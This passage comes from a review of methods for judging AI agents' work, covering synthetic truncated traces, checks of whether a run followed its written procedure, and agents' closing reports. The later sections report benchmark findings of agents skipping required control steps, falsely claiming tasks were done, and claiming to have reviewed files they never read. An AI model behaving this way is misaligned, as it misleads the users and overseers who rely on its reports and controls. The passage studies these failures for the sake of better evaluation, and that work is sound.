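| 50% | 0.67 | 9% | 11% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 37% | 44% |

A judge with these published scores could therefore miss one truncated trace in 30, or it could miss more than a third of them.

For *WONDERBREAD*, the other models' results narrow the range. A judge's precision is higher than *p* only if it passes a larger share of complete traces than of truncated ones. Claude 3 Sonnet's precision with the SOP was 0.58. So if all the models saw the same mix of traces and Claude did no worse than guessing, at most 58% of the traces were complete. The baseline would then be 0.73 or lower, and GPT-4 with the SOP would have passed no more than about 15% of the truncated traces. GPT-4's score therefore seems to reflect real skill at this test. ECLAIR's published results don't allow a similar estimate.

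F1 can also rank judges in the wrong order. If half the *WONDERBREAD* traces were complete, Gemini Pro 1 passed fewer than 2% of the truncated ones, yet its F1 of 0.40 is far below the 0.67 that a judge would get by passing every trace, complete or truncated.

In *UI-Genie*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge agents that operate phones. Unlike the earlier papers, theirs reports the share of successful runs in its test of whole-task verdicts, which was half. Their model had an F1 of 0.821, compared with 0.743 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.667 for GPT-4o and 0.589 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If "complete" is the positive verdict, as is usual, a judge that always answered "complete" would also score 0.667. GPT-4o need not have behaved that way, since other combinations of errors would give the same score, but its F1 is no evidence that it could recognise a failure.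 A reader who didn't know that half the runs were successful might have taken 0.667 for moderate success.

### Cuts that come too late or too early

A shortened trace gets the wrong label if the run had already reached its goal before the cut. One *WONDERBREAD* task is to find the best-selling product of 2022. The written procedure ends with a click on "Show Report" and a scroll down to a table, whose first row contains the answer. If that row is visible before the scroll, removing only the scroll leaves the answer in the screenshots. The judge is prompted to count a question as completed if the screenshots are enough to deduce the answer, so the correct verdict is "complete" even though the trace is labeled "incomplete".

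The benchmark's documentation contains this ambiguity. Its prompt asks whether the workflow was successfully completed, while its appendix defines the expected output as whether the sequence was truncated. These criteria give the same label for most cuts, but a late cut can leave a completed workflow, and the benchmark then counts a judge's correct answer to the prompt as a false positive.

Cutting traces short is less likely to produce wrong labels when the task changes something. In another *WONDERBREAD* task, the user sends a customer a message about an order, and the last step is to click "Submit Comment". Every cut removes that click, so every shortened trace is correctly labeled unfinished. The rule against wasted clicks also helps, because it leaves few actions after the goal is reached. Ordinary recordings tend to have more of these actions. If the clerk in Run 1 closed the form after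 saving, one cut in six would remove only that step, and the shortened trace would be wrongly labeled unfinished.

Where traces are cut can make a judge look better or worse than it is, because early cuts are easier to detect than late ones. A trace of Run 1 that stops after the purchase order contains no amount, no due date and no save, so the judge can detect the cut from any of the three omissions. Wornow and colleagues give one score for all cuts together, so a high score could hide poor performance on the cuts that matter most, where only the save is missing.

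Even so, truncated traces aren't always easy to recognise. When Xiao and colleagues showed their reward model only the current screen, its F1 on whole tasks was 0.605, below the 0.667 that a judge could get without looking at the trace. Adding one earlier screenshot raised F1 to 0.738, and adding five raised it to 0.821. The test mixed truncated traces with other kinds of failure, so these figures don't show how much history helps with truncated traces alone.

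### The failures that a cut cannot imitate

Some agents do stop early. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) describes two failed runs that went wrong at the same point, after the agent reached a "Theme" option. One run ended there, after four steps, while the other went on to six steps but achieved nothing more. Cutting a trace short can imitate the four-step run fairly well, but it can't produce the useless extra steps in the six-step run.

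Real failures are more varied than the ones truncation can produce. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) introduces GUI-RewardBench, a set of 321 desktop runs by two agents. Its failures include partly finished tasks and missing files, which truncation can produce. They also include wrong settings, and results that look right on the screen but don't match the state of the system. Truncation can't produce these because a truncated trace contains only correct steps from a run that went on to succeed.

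Run 4, in which the save failed silently, is a failure of this last kind. Its trace has a final click, a plausible closing screen and a confident message, all of which are missing from a truncated version of Run 1. A judge could score perfectly on truncated traces just by checking for the last expected action, but that check would also pass Run 4.

This is probably one reason judges look worse on real runs. Rosset and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o, passed 45% of failed runs, whereas the ECLAIR figures imply a rate of about 9%, assuming half the traces were complete. The models, prompts and tasks all differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of truncation alone.

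When researchers cut short recordings of agents instead of people, the missing ending can reveal that an example is negative. Successful agent runs usually end with a statement that the task is done, and truncated ones don't, so a judge could learn to look for the statement and ignore the work. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by treating "task complete" as one more action that an agent can take. Their model judges whether that action would be right at a given point, based on everything that came before. A truncated trace then becomes an example of an agent that declares success too soon.

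Wornow and colleagues proposed two uses, deciding when to stop and auditing finished runs, and truncation is much better suited to testing the first. Halfway through a run that is going well, an agent deciding whether to continue has exactly the trace that a cut would produce. An auditor sees only runs that have already ended, and many of the failed ones will have ended with a claim of success.

### Other ways to make failures

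Researchers can collect real failures by running an agent many times. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) reset the environment before each attempt and used a task verifier to sort the runs into successes and failures. The failures included early stops, but also errors that no one would think to create by editing a human recording, such as confusing similar targets and falling into model-specific traps.

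This approach requires an environment that can be reset and a dependable verifier. Scripted checks can be too strict, as Lù and colleagues found, and a dataset that relied on them would label many successes as failures. Replaying a run can also give a different result. GUI-RewardBench replayed each of 327 candidate runs three times on separate virtual machines and discarded six whose final states varied. A company could replay runs on a test copy of its accounting system, but not on the live one.

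Human labels avoid the need for a script, but a person who has only the recording can't see a silent failure any better than a model can.

Negative examples can also be made without cutting the recording. *AgentSynth*, by Xie and colleagues, slightly altered the results of successful desktop runs. Another method is to rewrite the instruction, as *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) did with videos of robots. From a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot, the system could generate the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which the robot had only partly fulfilled, or to clean the pot, which it had not begun. For invoices, the instruction could give an amount of 840 while the recording shows a clerk entering 480. The trace would still end normally with a saved record, so a judge that only checked for the final click would miss the wrong amount.

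Xiao and colleagues made two other kinds of negative example from successful phone recordings. They replaced part of a run with actions from a different task in the same app, and they added unnecessary steps after the goal was reached. A run with added steps can still be complete. If a clerk saves an invoice and then opens an unrelated menu, the invoice is still in the system. Xiao and colleagues label such a run negative because the agent failed to recognise that it had finished. A judge trained on these examples learns to penalise inefficiency as well as failure, so its "incomplete" verdict doesn't always mean that the agent missed the goal.

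Choosing *k* more carefully would fix several of the problems with random cuts. Most workflows that change a record have one action that commits the change, such as a click on "Save" or "Submit". Cutting just before that action always gives a correct label and removes as little as possible. The *WONDERBREAD* logs record which page element each click landed on, so a program could find many of these actions by the text on the button.

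ECLAIR's test of single steps suggests a way to get closer to Run 4. A researcher could keep the click on save, rather than remove it, and replace the last screen with a copy of the one before. If the program normally confirms a save, the edited trace would show a click that had no effect, and a judge should reject it. The edit would be useless in a program that never confirms a save, because the trace would look the same as a successful one.

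### What robotics adds

Robotics researchers also had too few examples of failure. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, consists of successes. Lee and colleagues used part of it to train a model that watches a video of a robot and scores the outcome from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). They note that in 2025 Zhang and colleagues had already made training examples by "rewinding" demonstrations, but criticise that method for ignoring what the demonstration contained.

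Their own method cuts each successful video at an early, a middle and a late point. It is more careful than ECLAIR's version in two ways. A truncated video can receive partial credit, so a robot that has almost closed a drawer scores higher than one that hasn't moved. A model then checks each label against the video and rejects those that don't fit, which should catch many of the cuts that came too late. People also checked every label in the test set.

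Lee and colleagues then retrained the smaller of their two models without some of the artificial failures. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one, so lower is better. RoboArena is the part of the test with real failures, scored by people.

| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
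| Without truncated videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without truncated videos or rewritten instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on truncated videos clearly improved results on the full test, but it made almost no difference on real failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that the cuts expose the model to more kinds of failure without harming its performance on real ones. But outside RoboArena, every failure in the test was artificial, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognise the researchers' edits. On computer tasks, Song and colleagues' video judge similarly did best on failures made in the same way as its training examples.

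The RoboArena result is also limited because all three versions of the model trained on real RoboArena failures, which may have left little for the artificial ones to add. Those real failures come from a single type of robot. Without artificial failures, the model saw only perfect scores for every other type, and its error on the whole test rose to 1.450.

A later experiment gives better evidence that artificial failures can prepare a judge for real ones. Lee and colleagues used the larger model's scores to train a robot arm by trial and error on two new tasks. Its success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person scored the attempts. At moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with human scoring. The judge had never trained on a real failure by this type of arm.

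The experiment doesn't separate the effect of truncated videos from the effect of rewritten instructions. Its tasks also had results that a camera can see, unlike a save that fails silently.

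## Checking whether the procedure was followed

Only a conformance check can reject Run 3, which saved a correct invoice without matching it to the purchase order.

A conformance check needs more evidence than a completion check. The judge needs the SOP, because the goal of recording the invoice doesn't mention purchase orders. It also needs the whole trace. One screenshot of the ledger can prove that the agent saved an invoice, but the judge must review everything the agent did before concluding that it never opened the purchase order. A judge that keeps only a few screenshots might drop the one that shows the agent matching the invoice to the purchase order, and then fail a run that followed the procedure.

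The judge also has to map recorded actions to SOP steps. Step C, "enter the amount", might appear in the trace as a click on a field, three keystrokes and a press of Tab, while step B might take a search, a scroll and a second window. In *WONDERBREAD*, Wornow and colleagues warn the judging model that one screenshot may correspond to several steps of the written guide. The mapping is easier for agents that call named tools instead of clicking, because a log entry such as "match purchase order" identifies the step. Most of the recent evidence comes from these agents.

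A general score for process, like the Universal Verifier's, is no substitute because it doesn't consult the SOP.

### Two tests with very different results

In both of their 2024 papers, Wornow and colleagues tested whether a model could judge conformance to a standard operating procedure (SOP). The model received the goal, the SOP and a recording, and had to decide whether the recording followed the SOP exactly. Positive examples paired a full recording with its own SOP. For negative examples, they shuffled the recording's frames or deleted some of them at random.

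| Test | Judge | Workflows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAIR | GPT-4 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| *WONDERBREAD* | GPT-4 | 162 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| *WONDERBREAD* | Gemini Pro 1 | 162 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

GPT-4 looks competent in ECLAIR's test and nearly useless in *WONDERBREAD*'s. ECLAIR's recordings came from two websites, while *WONDERBREAD*'s came from a more varied set of four. Longer procedures probably don't explain the gap, because the human-written SOPs averaged 8.7 steps in ECLAIR and 8.4 in *WONDERBREAD*.

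The share of conforming traces, which neither paper reports, could account for part of the fall in precision. If half the *WONDERBREAD* traces conformed, GPT-4 accepted 18% of those and about 17% of the deviating ones, which is barely better than guessing. If only one in five conformed, it accepted about 4% of the deviating ones, which would be respectable. But the share can't explain the fall in recall from 0.83 to 0.18, because recall is calculated from the conforming traces alone.

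The meaning of the recall figure also depends on which label counts as positive. Wornow and colleagues call the unaltered recordings "positives", so a recall of 0.18 should mean that GPT-4 rejected 82% of the runs that had followed the SOP. If the scoring had instead treated "deviating" as positive, it would mean that GPT-4 missed 82% of the deviations. A company would respond to these two faults in opposite ways, because the first would send reviewers many false alarms and the second would rarely alert them to real deviations.

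On the first reading, the most likely cause is the wording of the question. When GPT-4 had the SOP, it recognised 90% of the unaltered recordings as complete. In the conformance test, it was again given unaltered recordings from the same dataset with their SOPs, but it accepted only 18%. The instructions for that test are inconsistent, because they first allow any run whose "general flow" matches the guide, then require the model to fail a run if any step is missing or out of order. They also invite the model to list inaccurate steps, which may encourage it to find some.

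The SOPs could have made a strict reading worse. Wornow and colleagues asked the writers of their best SOPs to cover edge cases, for example by telling the user to scroll if the right order isn't visible. If the order was already visible, the recording would contain no scroll, and a judge that required every written step would fail it.

This still leaves ECLAIR's 0.83 unexplained, since Wornow and colleagues describe that test too as a check of whether the trace "exactly followed" the SOP. Prompt wording can explain the difference between the two papers only if the prompts differed more than their descriptions do. The F1 scores are weak evidence either way. A judge that called every trace conforming would match ECLAIR's F1 of 0.85 if 74% of the traces conformed, and would match GPT-4's 0.27 in *WONDERBREAD* if only 16% did.

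### A deleted frame is not a skipped step

Deleting a frame from a recording doesn't change what happened in the run. Suppose a researcher removes the screenshot taken just after the clerk entered the amount. The next screenshot shows the due date, with the amount still in the field above it. A judge that concludes the clerk entered the amount is right, but the test marks it wrong. If an agent had skipped that step, the amount field would be empty on every later screen.

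Step B is different because matching an invoice to an order may change nothing on the form. If the researcher deletes both the screenshots and the logged actions for that step, the result looks exactly like Run 3. So deletion imitates a skipped step well only when the step has no visible effect, and a random deletion will often remove a step that does have one.

Shuffling is also flawed because it produces sequences that couldn't have happened, in which an amount appears, vanishes and comes back. A judge can reject such a trace without reading the SOP. When an agent enters the due date before the amount, the screens make sense, and the judge needs the SOP to know that the order was wrong.

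A better way to make negative examples would be to leave the recording unchanged and add a step to the SOP, such as "check the supplier's bank details". The recording would be authentic, and the added step would be missing from it. Pairing one person's *WONDERBREAD* recording with another person's SOP for the same workflow would also be better, because the deviations would be natural, although someone would have to confirm that the two people did the workflow differently.

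### Replay, alignment and fitness

Businesses checked whether procedures were followed long before language models existed. Process mining studies business processes through the event logs that software keeps, and conformance checking is the part of it that compares those logs with a prescribed process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques. All three need a log and a model of the process, which can be a diagram or a set of rules.

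Rule-based checking derives separate rules from the model, such as "D must follow A" or "do either E or F, but not both", and counts how many a trace violates. Token replay runs the trace through the model one step at a time, using tokens to track its position. Each correct step consumes a token and produces the next one. When the trace lacks a step that the model requires, the replay inserts the missing token to continue and records this as a violation. The trace's score depends on how many tokens were missing or left over.

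Alignment looks for the permitted sequence that is closest to the trace. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes it as the state of the art. The method pairs up the trace and the model with three kinds of move:

- A synchronous move pairs a step in the trace with the same step in the model. It costs nothing.
- A log move marks a step that the trace contains but the model doesn't expect at that point.
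- A model move marks a step that the model requires but the trace lacks at that point.

Many alignments are usually possible, and *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) defines an optimal one as an alignment that no other beats on total cost. Fitness then puts the cost on a scale from 0 to 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment / worst-case cost)

In the invoice example, let every log move and model move cost 1, and let the worst case be an alignment that pairs no steps at all. Run 3 skipped step B, so its trace is A, C, D, E:

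| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | A | – | C | D | E |
| SOP | A | B | C | D | E |

The only gap is a model move on B, so one step is unpaired. In the worst case, all four steps of the trace and all five steps of the SOP would be unpaired, for a total of nine. The fitness is therefore 1 − 1/9 = 0.89.

Now suppose that another agent does match the purchase order, but only after it has filled in the form. Its trace is A, C, D, B, E:

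| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | A | – | C | D | B | E |
| SOP | A | B | C | D | – | E |

Step B is missing from its position in the SOP and appears at a different one, which counts as 2 deviations. The maximum is 5 + 5 = 10, so the fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

The run that skipped the match (step B) therefore scores higher than the run that performed it late. An accountant would rank them the other way round, because step B is meant to stop a bad invoice before the agent saves it, and the late match could still do that. Only the late run satisfies the rule "B before E", which requires a match before every save.

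The problem is that the model and the penalties for deviations treat the SOP as one exact sequence of equally important steps. Process models can be less strict, and the one in Rehse and colleagues' example lets two activities happen in either order. If the invoice model allowed B at any point between A and E, the run that did B late would have a fitness of 1, and the run that skipped B would still have 0.89.

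Another remedy is to weight the penalties. Suppose a missing B has a penalty of 5 and every other unmatched step still has a penalty of 1. The run that skipped B then has a penalty of 5 out of a worst case of 13, for a fitness of 0.62. For the late run, the lowest total penalty now comes from pairing B and treating C and D as misplaced, which gives 4 out of 14, for a fitness of 0.71.

A company could also drop the sequence and score a short list of rules instead. In the last column of the table, the rules that A, C, D and E must occur have a weight of 1 each, and the rule "B before E" has a weight of 5.

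| Run | Matches the SOP exactly? | Fitness, equal costs | Fitness, missing B costs 5 | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, C, D, E (B skipped) | No | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| A, C, D, B, E (B late) | No | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Exact matching rejects both deviating runs without distinguishing them, and alignment that penalizes all deviations equally ranks them in the wrong order. The rules separate them clearly, but only because someone decided in advance that step B matters and the order of the other steps doesn't.

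Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) aligns a model's written reasoning with a reference and uses the result as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules for agents in a form of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Their compliance score works like the last column of the table:

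compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules / weight of all rules)

Because a program checks the rules against the log of tool calls, the same trace always gets the same score.

### How often agents break the procedure

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as looping over a list or choosing a branch based on an earlier result. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names, so a model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Each model did 360 runs.

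Of the six groups of rules, every model had its lowest pass rate on those about the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but satisfied only 15% of those ordering rules. Qwen3-Next-80B had a high compliance score of 0.87 but gave the right answer in only 43% of its runs. Neither measure could therefore have been used in place of the other. Some of the ordering violations occurred because models sent several calls at once when the procedure required them one after another. Whether that matters depends on the task. In the invoice example, it would be harmless for C and D but not for B and E.

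Other benchmarks test rules like an office's own. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed SOPBench, gave agents 663 tasks in five settings, including a bank, a healthcare provider and a motor-vehicle office. Before an agent books a driving test, for instance, it must verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. A run passes only if the agent broke no rules, left the database in the right state and made every required check before the action that depended on it.

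The last condition catches lucky guesses, since an agent that books a test for an eligible customer without looking anything up leaves the same database as one that checked first. The benchmark also accepts different routes where the rules allow them, such as identifying a customer by password or by social security number. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. OpenAI's o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it attempted. Those models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

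The similarly named *SOP-Bench* (2025) has more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for 12 business domains, but it mainly scores outcomes. *MENTOR* (2026) reports that this scoring is flawed because it checks what the tools return but not what the agent sent them. In the patient-intake tasks, a simulated registration tool returns the correct stored record whatever the agent enters. Agents often passed after ignoring the results of earlier lookups and sending the wrong details, so a pass on these tasks does not show that the agent followed the procedure.

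#### Regulated customer service

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It has 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, such as banking, insurance and government benefits. In one task, a customer reports an unauthorised payment by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, a US regulation obliges it to tell the customer so and give an address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without doing this.

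The researchers turned 53 such obligations into cards, each linking a legal source to the evidence a trace should contain. Fixed rules check the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a model judges requirements about language, such as a ban on misleading promises. A run must pass every check to count as following the process.

Seven models produced 840 runs. The agent reached the right outcome in 69.3% of them, but only 13.8% passed on both outcome and process. Four out of five successful runs had broken at least one requirement. The gap was widest in banking, where 94% of runs reached the right outcome and 6% passed both checks. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% of its runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in only 13.3%.

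The reliability of these figures depends largely on the model that judged the language. Of the 466 runs that succeeded improperly, 329 were classed as improper on its verdict alone. An expert reviewed 120 traces, and the judge agreed with the expert on 88% of them. The published rates imply that it wrongly passed 10 runs and wrongly failed 4, so its errors made the agents look slightly better than they were. But the researchers had used the same traces to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones. When a newer model judged 720 of the runs instead, the share passing both checks barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.7%.

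The choice of rules had a much larger effect. Normally, the benchmark's software submits a form only after the customer has confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks that concerned only the method of submission, the share rose to 18.3%, and chance could explain the remaining difference from 20.8%.

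#### The older benchmark and its hidden violations

Yu and colleagues note that the τ-bench paper had already acknowledged the problem. An agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct final state.

The "corrupt successes" that Cao and colleagues found on τ-bench include violations of this sort, but most of the faults were of other kinds. They checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 95%. Actions that broke policy made up 35% of the faults for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 24% for Mistral-Large-3. The rest were mostly false statements about policies or data, along with misread requests and promised actions that the agent never carried out.

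Requiring runs to be free of violations also changed the models' ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks by 68% to 61%, but only 16% of its runs were both successful and free of violations, compared with 27% of Kimi's.

The share of successes that break the rules ranges from 28% in *BABA-Bench* to 80% in *CXBench*. In τ-bench, it falls between these figures or close to either one, depending on the model. The same runs will show more violations under a benchmark with more or broader requirements, so these numbers don't measure a single tendency of agents. In all three benchmarks, though, a correct final state is poor evidence of a correct procedure.

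#### When the instruction is about method

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied a simpler kind of procedure. Agents had to review 50 files one at a time, although they had a tool that could read them all at once. The tool log showed what they did.

Shin's main result is that six models followed the method in none of 60 sessions. But the paper reports that the instruction in those sessions was "check these files", which may not have made the method clear. When the instruction was "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini always complied, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 93% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never. In a separate experiment, one corrective prompt fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions. Clear instructions can therefore often change the default behaviour behind the 0% result, though not for every model.

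Compliance also varied with the kind of step. When the procedure required it, agents recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but found and masked personal data before analysing a file in 4%. They had no batch tool in the masking task, so a faster tool can't have tempted them to skip the step. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations more than it rewards doing things in order. The experiments are consistent with that explanation but don't test it directly, and the models are now old.

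### Does the route matter?

There is some merit in the objection that an organisation wants its invoices recorded and shouldn't care how. Wornow and colleagues point out that many sequences of actions can lead to the same goal, and an agent may find a better one than the one in the SOP. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* lists the discovery of unplanned good practices among the benefits of conformance checking, which implies that some deviations are improvements.

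SOPs also go out of date. At a hospital that Wornow and colleagues studied, quarterly software updates and changes to insurers' websites kept breaking a robot that followed fixed rules. A written procedure that names particular buttons would go out of date just as quickly, and an agent that found the new button would fail a literal conformance check. Even a current procedure can be harmful, and Elkoussy and Perez point out that a high compliance score does not make such a procedure safe.

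Experts have to write the rules for a procedure check and keep them up to date. Rehse and colleagues report that businesses still make little use of conformance checking, partly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because many have no process model to check against. An outcome check also needs someone to define success, and Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions. But an outcome check lets the agent choose how to reach the outcome.

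These are good reasons not to enforce every click, but they don't justify ignoring steps meant to prevent rare or hidden harm. Suppose 2 of 100 invoices are for goods the company never ordered. An agent that always skips matching (step B) still copies every amount and date correctly, so all 100 runs reach the stated goal, but the company pays two fraudulent invoices. For the other 98, matching would not have changed the final record.

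Changing the goal to "record only valid invoices" would help catch the two bad ones, provided that whoever checks the outcome matches the invoices to the orders. It wouldn't show that the agent was merely lucky with the 98 good ones, and it wouldn't cover duties that are owed to someone regardless of the result. A bank customer who is never told about the need for written confirmation has lost something even if the dispute succeeds, and so has a patient whose records an agent shares without consent.

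An experiment by Elkoussy and Perez suggests why relying on luck is risky. They asked models to find where certain functions were defined in 16 public software projects, using tools to search the files. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly about half the time, but none of those correct answers was fully supported by what it had looked up. It had apparently remembered the projects from training. Across the models, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for popular projects to 24% for obscure ones. The obscure projects may also have differed in size and complexity, so memory may not fully explain the drop. Still, an agent that skips the lookup can do well in a trial on familiar cases and then badly on a company's actual cases.

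The sensible compromise is a conformance check that enforces controls and ignores habits. In the invoice SOP, the rule "B before E" is a control because it protects the company's money, whereas the order of C and D is just how someone happened to write the steps down. Such a check would avoid failing most harmless shortcuts and leave the expert with far fewer rules to maintain.

Even a small set of rules needs careful wording. "If the agent matches the order, it must do so before saving" seems to mean the same as "B before E", but a run that never matches the order satisfies it. Elkoussy and Perez had a similar problem when they required every name in an answer to appear in the tools' output. An agent that declined to answer passed because it had named nothing.

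For the most important controls, software can block the action instead of reporting the violation afterwards. The accounting system might stop the agent from saving an invoice before matching it to an order. Elkoussy and Perez tried two versions. Blocking a wrong call with a warning, but letting the agent repeat it, improved compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four of them, because it left them no chance to recover. In a live system, a forced stop could also leave a transaction half finished.

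When an agent works only through screens, the trace may not show every step it performed. For example, if a clerk matches an invoice by glancing at a purchase order already open in another window, the trace may contain no action for step B. The SOP can require the agent to enter the order number on the form so that the check leaves evidence, although an agent could still copy the number without comparing the amounts.

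## What agents report about their own work

After a run, many users read only the agent's closing report. Researchers can test this report as they would any other judge's verdict, by comparing it with the trace or with the system the agent changed.

The invoice workflow offers an example of each way in which a report can go wrong:

- **Misjudging the state.** In Run 4, the agent reports that it saved the invoice because it clicked save, but the save failed.
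- **Claiming an action it didn't take.** In Run 3, the agent could report that it matched the invoice to the purchase order, although it never opened the order.
- **Leaving out a known gap.** Suppose the agent looked for the purchase order, couldn't find it and saved the invoice anyway. The report "invoice recorded with amount and due date" would be true, but an accountant would assume that the match had taken place.

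To notice the missing purchase order, a reader has to compare the report with both the trace and the SOP.

### When "done" is false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 1,730 of them, the database didn't end in the required state. Advani searched the closing messages of these failed runs for claims such as "has been processed" and for admissions such as "I cannot". The agents claimed success in 36% of the failed runs. In 44%, they admitted failure, asked for confirmation or handed the case to a person. The rest were ambiguous. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasoned at length about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

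These labels would also apply to an agent that issued a refund for the wrong amount and announced it, so the 36% probably includes both actions that agents invented and real actions whose results they misjudged.

The share of failed runs that end in a claim of success is a false positive rate. A user who reads "done" needs a different figure, the share of success claims that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs on τ²-bench also ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims (7%) were false. This figure is low mainly because the agents succeeded in 82% of their runs. In *BABA-Bench*, where agents reached every required outcome in fewer than half of their runs, Vasudevan and colleagues found that 233 of 717 clear claims of completion (32%) were false.

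*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the agent's verdict more cleanly. Its agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, which they could observe only through cameras and sensor readings. An agent ended a run by calling a "done" function with a yes-or-no claim of success, and a hidden verifier then checked the physical result. A configuration is a model plus its harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls what it sees. Each configuration made 75 attempts.

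| Agents | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, eight models | 36% | About 7% |
| Patient advocacy, 14 models | 22% | 32% |
| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 15% (3 of 20) | 5% (3 of 57) |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | 34% (13 of 38) | 27% (13 of 49) |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 27% (11 of 41) | 27% (11 of 41) |

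The robot agents' mistakes were nearly all false claims of success. Across the three configurations, agents reported failure after only 2 of 126 successful attempts. The two Opus configurations differ less than they appear to in the table, because many failed attempts hit a time or tool limit before the agent could give a verdict. In failed attempts where the agent did give a verdict, Opus wrongly claimed success 48% of the time in both harnesses, compared with 18% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's different harness may have contributed to the gap.

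A status field can also carry no information. Advani examined published runs of four agent designs, using models from around 2024, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. Two designs reported success whenever they finished, whatever the result. The other two sometimes reported failure, but they reported success in 76% of the failed runs where they filled in the field.

### OverclaimBench: files the agent never read

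In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report their actions accurately. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent must review a set of files. The tasks are to write a planning brief from a software team's backlog, vet mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release.

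The researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and each set of files fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, with 20 runs per model and scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files left part of the request unanswered.

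A program measures coverage from the tool calls:

1. For each file, it finds the lines that appear in no other file in the scenario.
2. It collects all the text that tools returned to the agent and to any subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work.
3. It counts a file as touched if at least one of the file's unique lines appears in that text. A file name or path isn't enough.
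4. It counts coverage as complete only if the agent touched every file.

The model Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the agent's final report and the coverage result. It sorts each incomplete run by whether the agent falsely claims full coverage, doesn't mention the gap, or admits it.

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

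| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed full coverage | Incomplete runs: silent about the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
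| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

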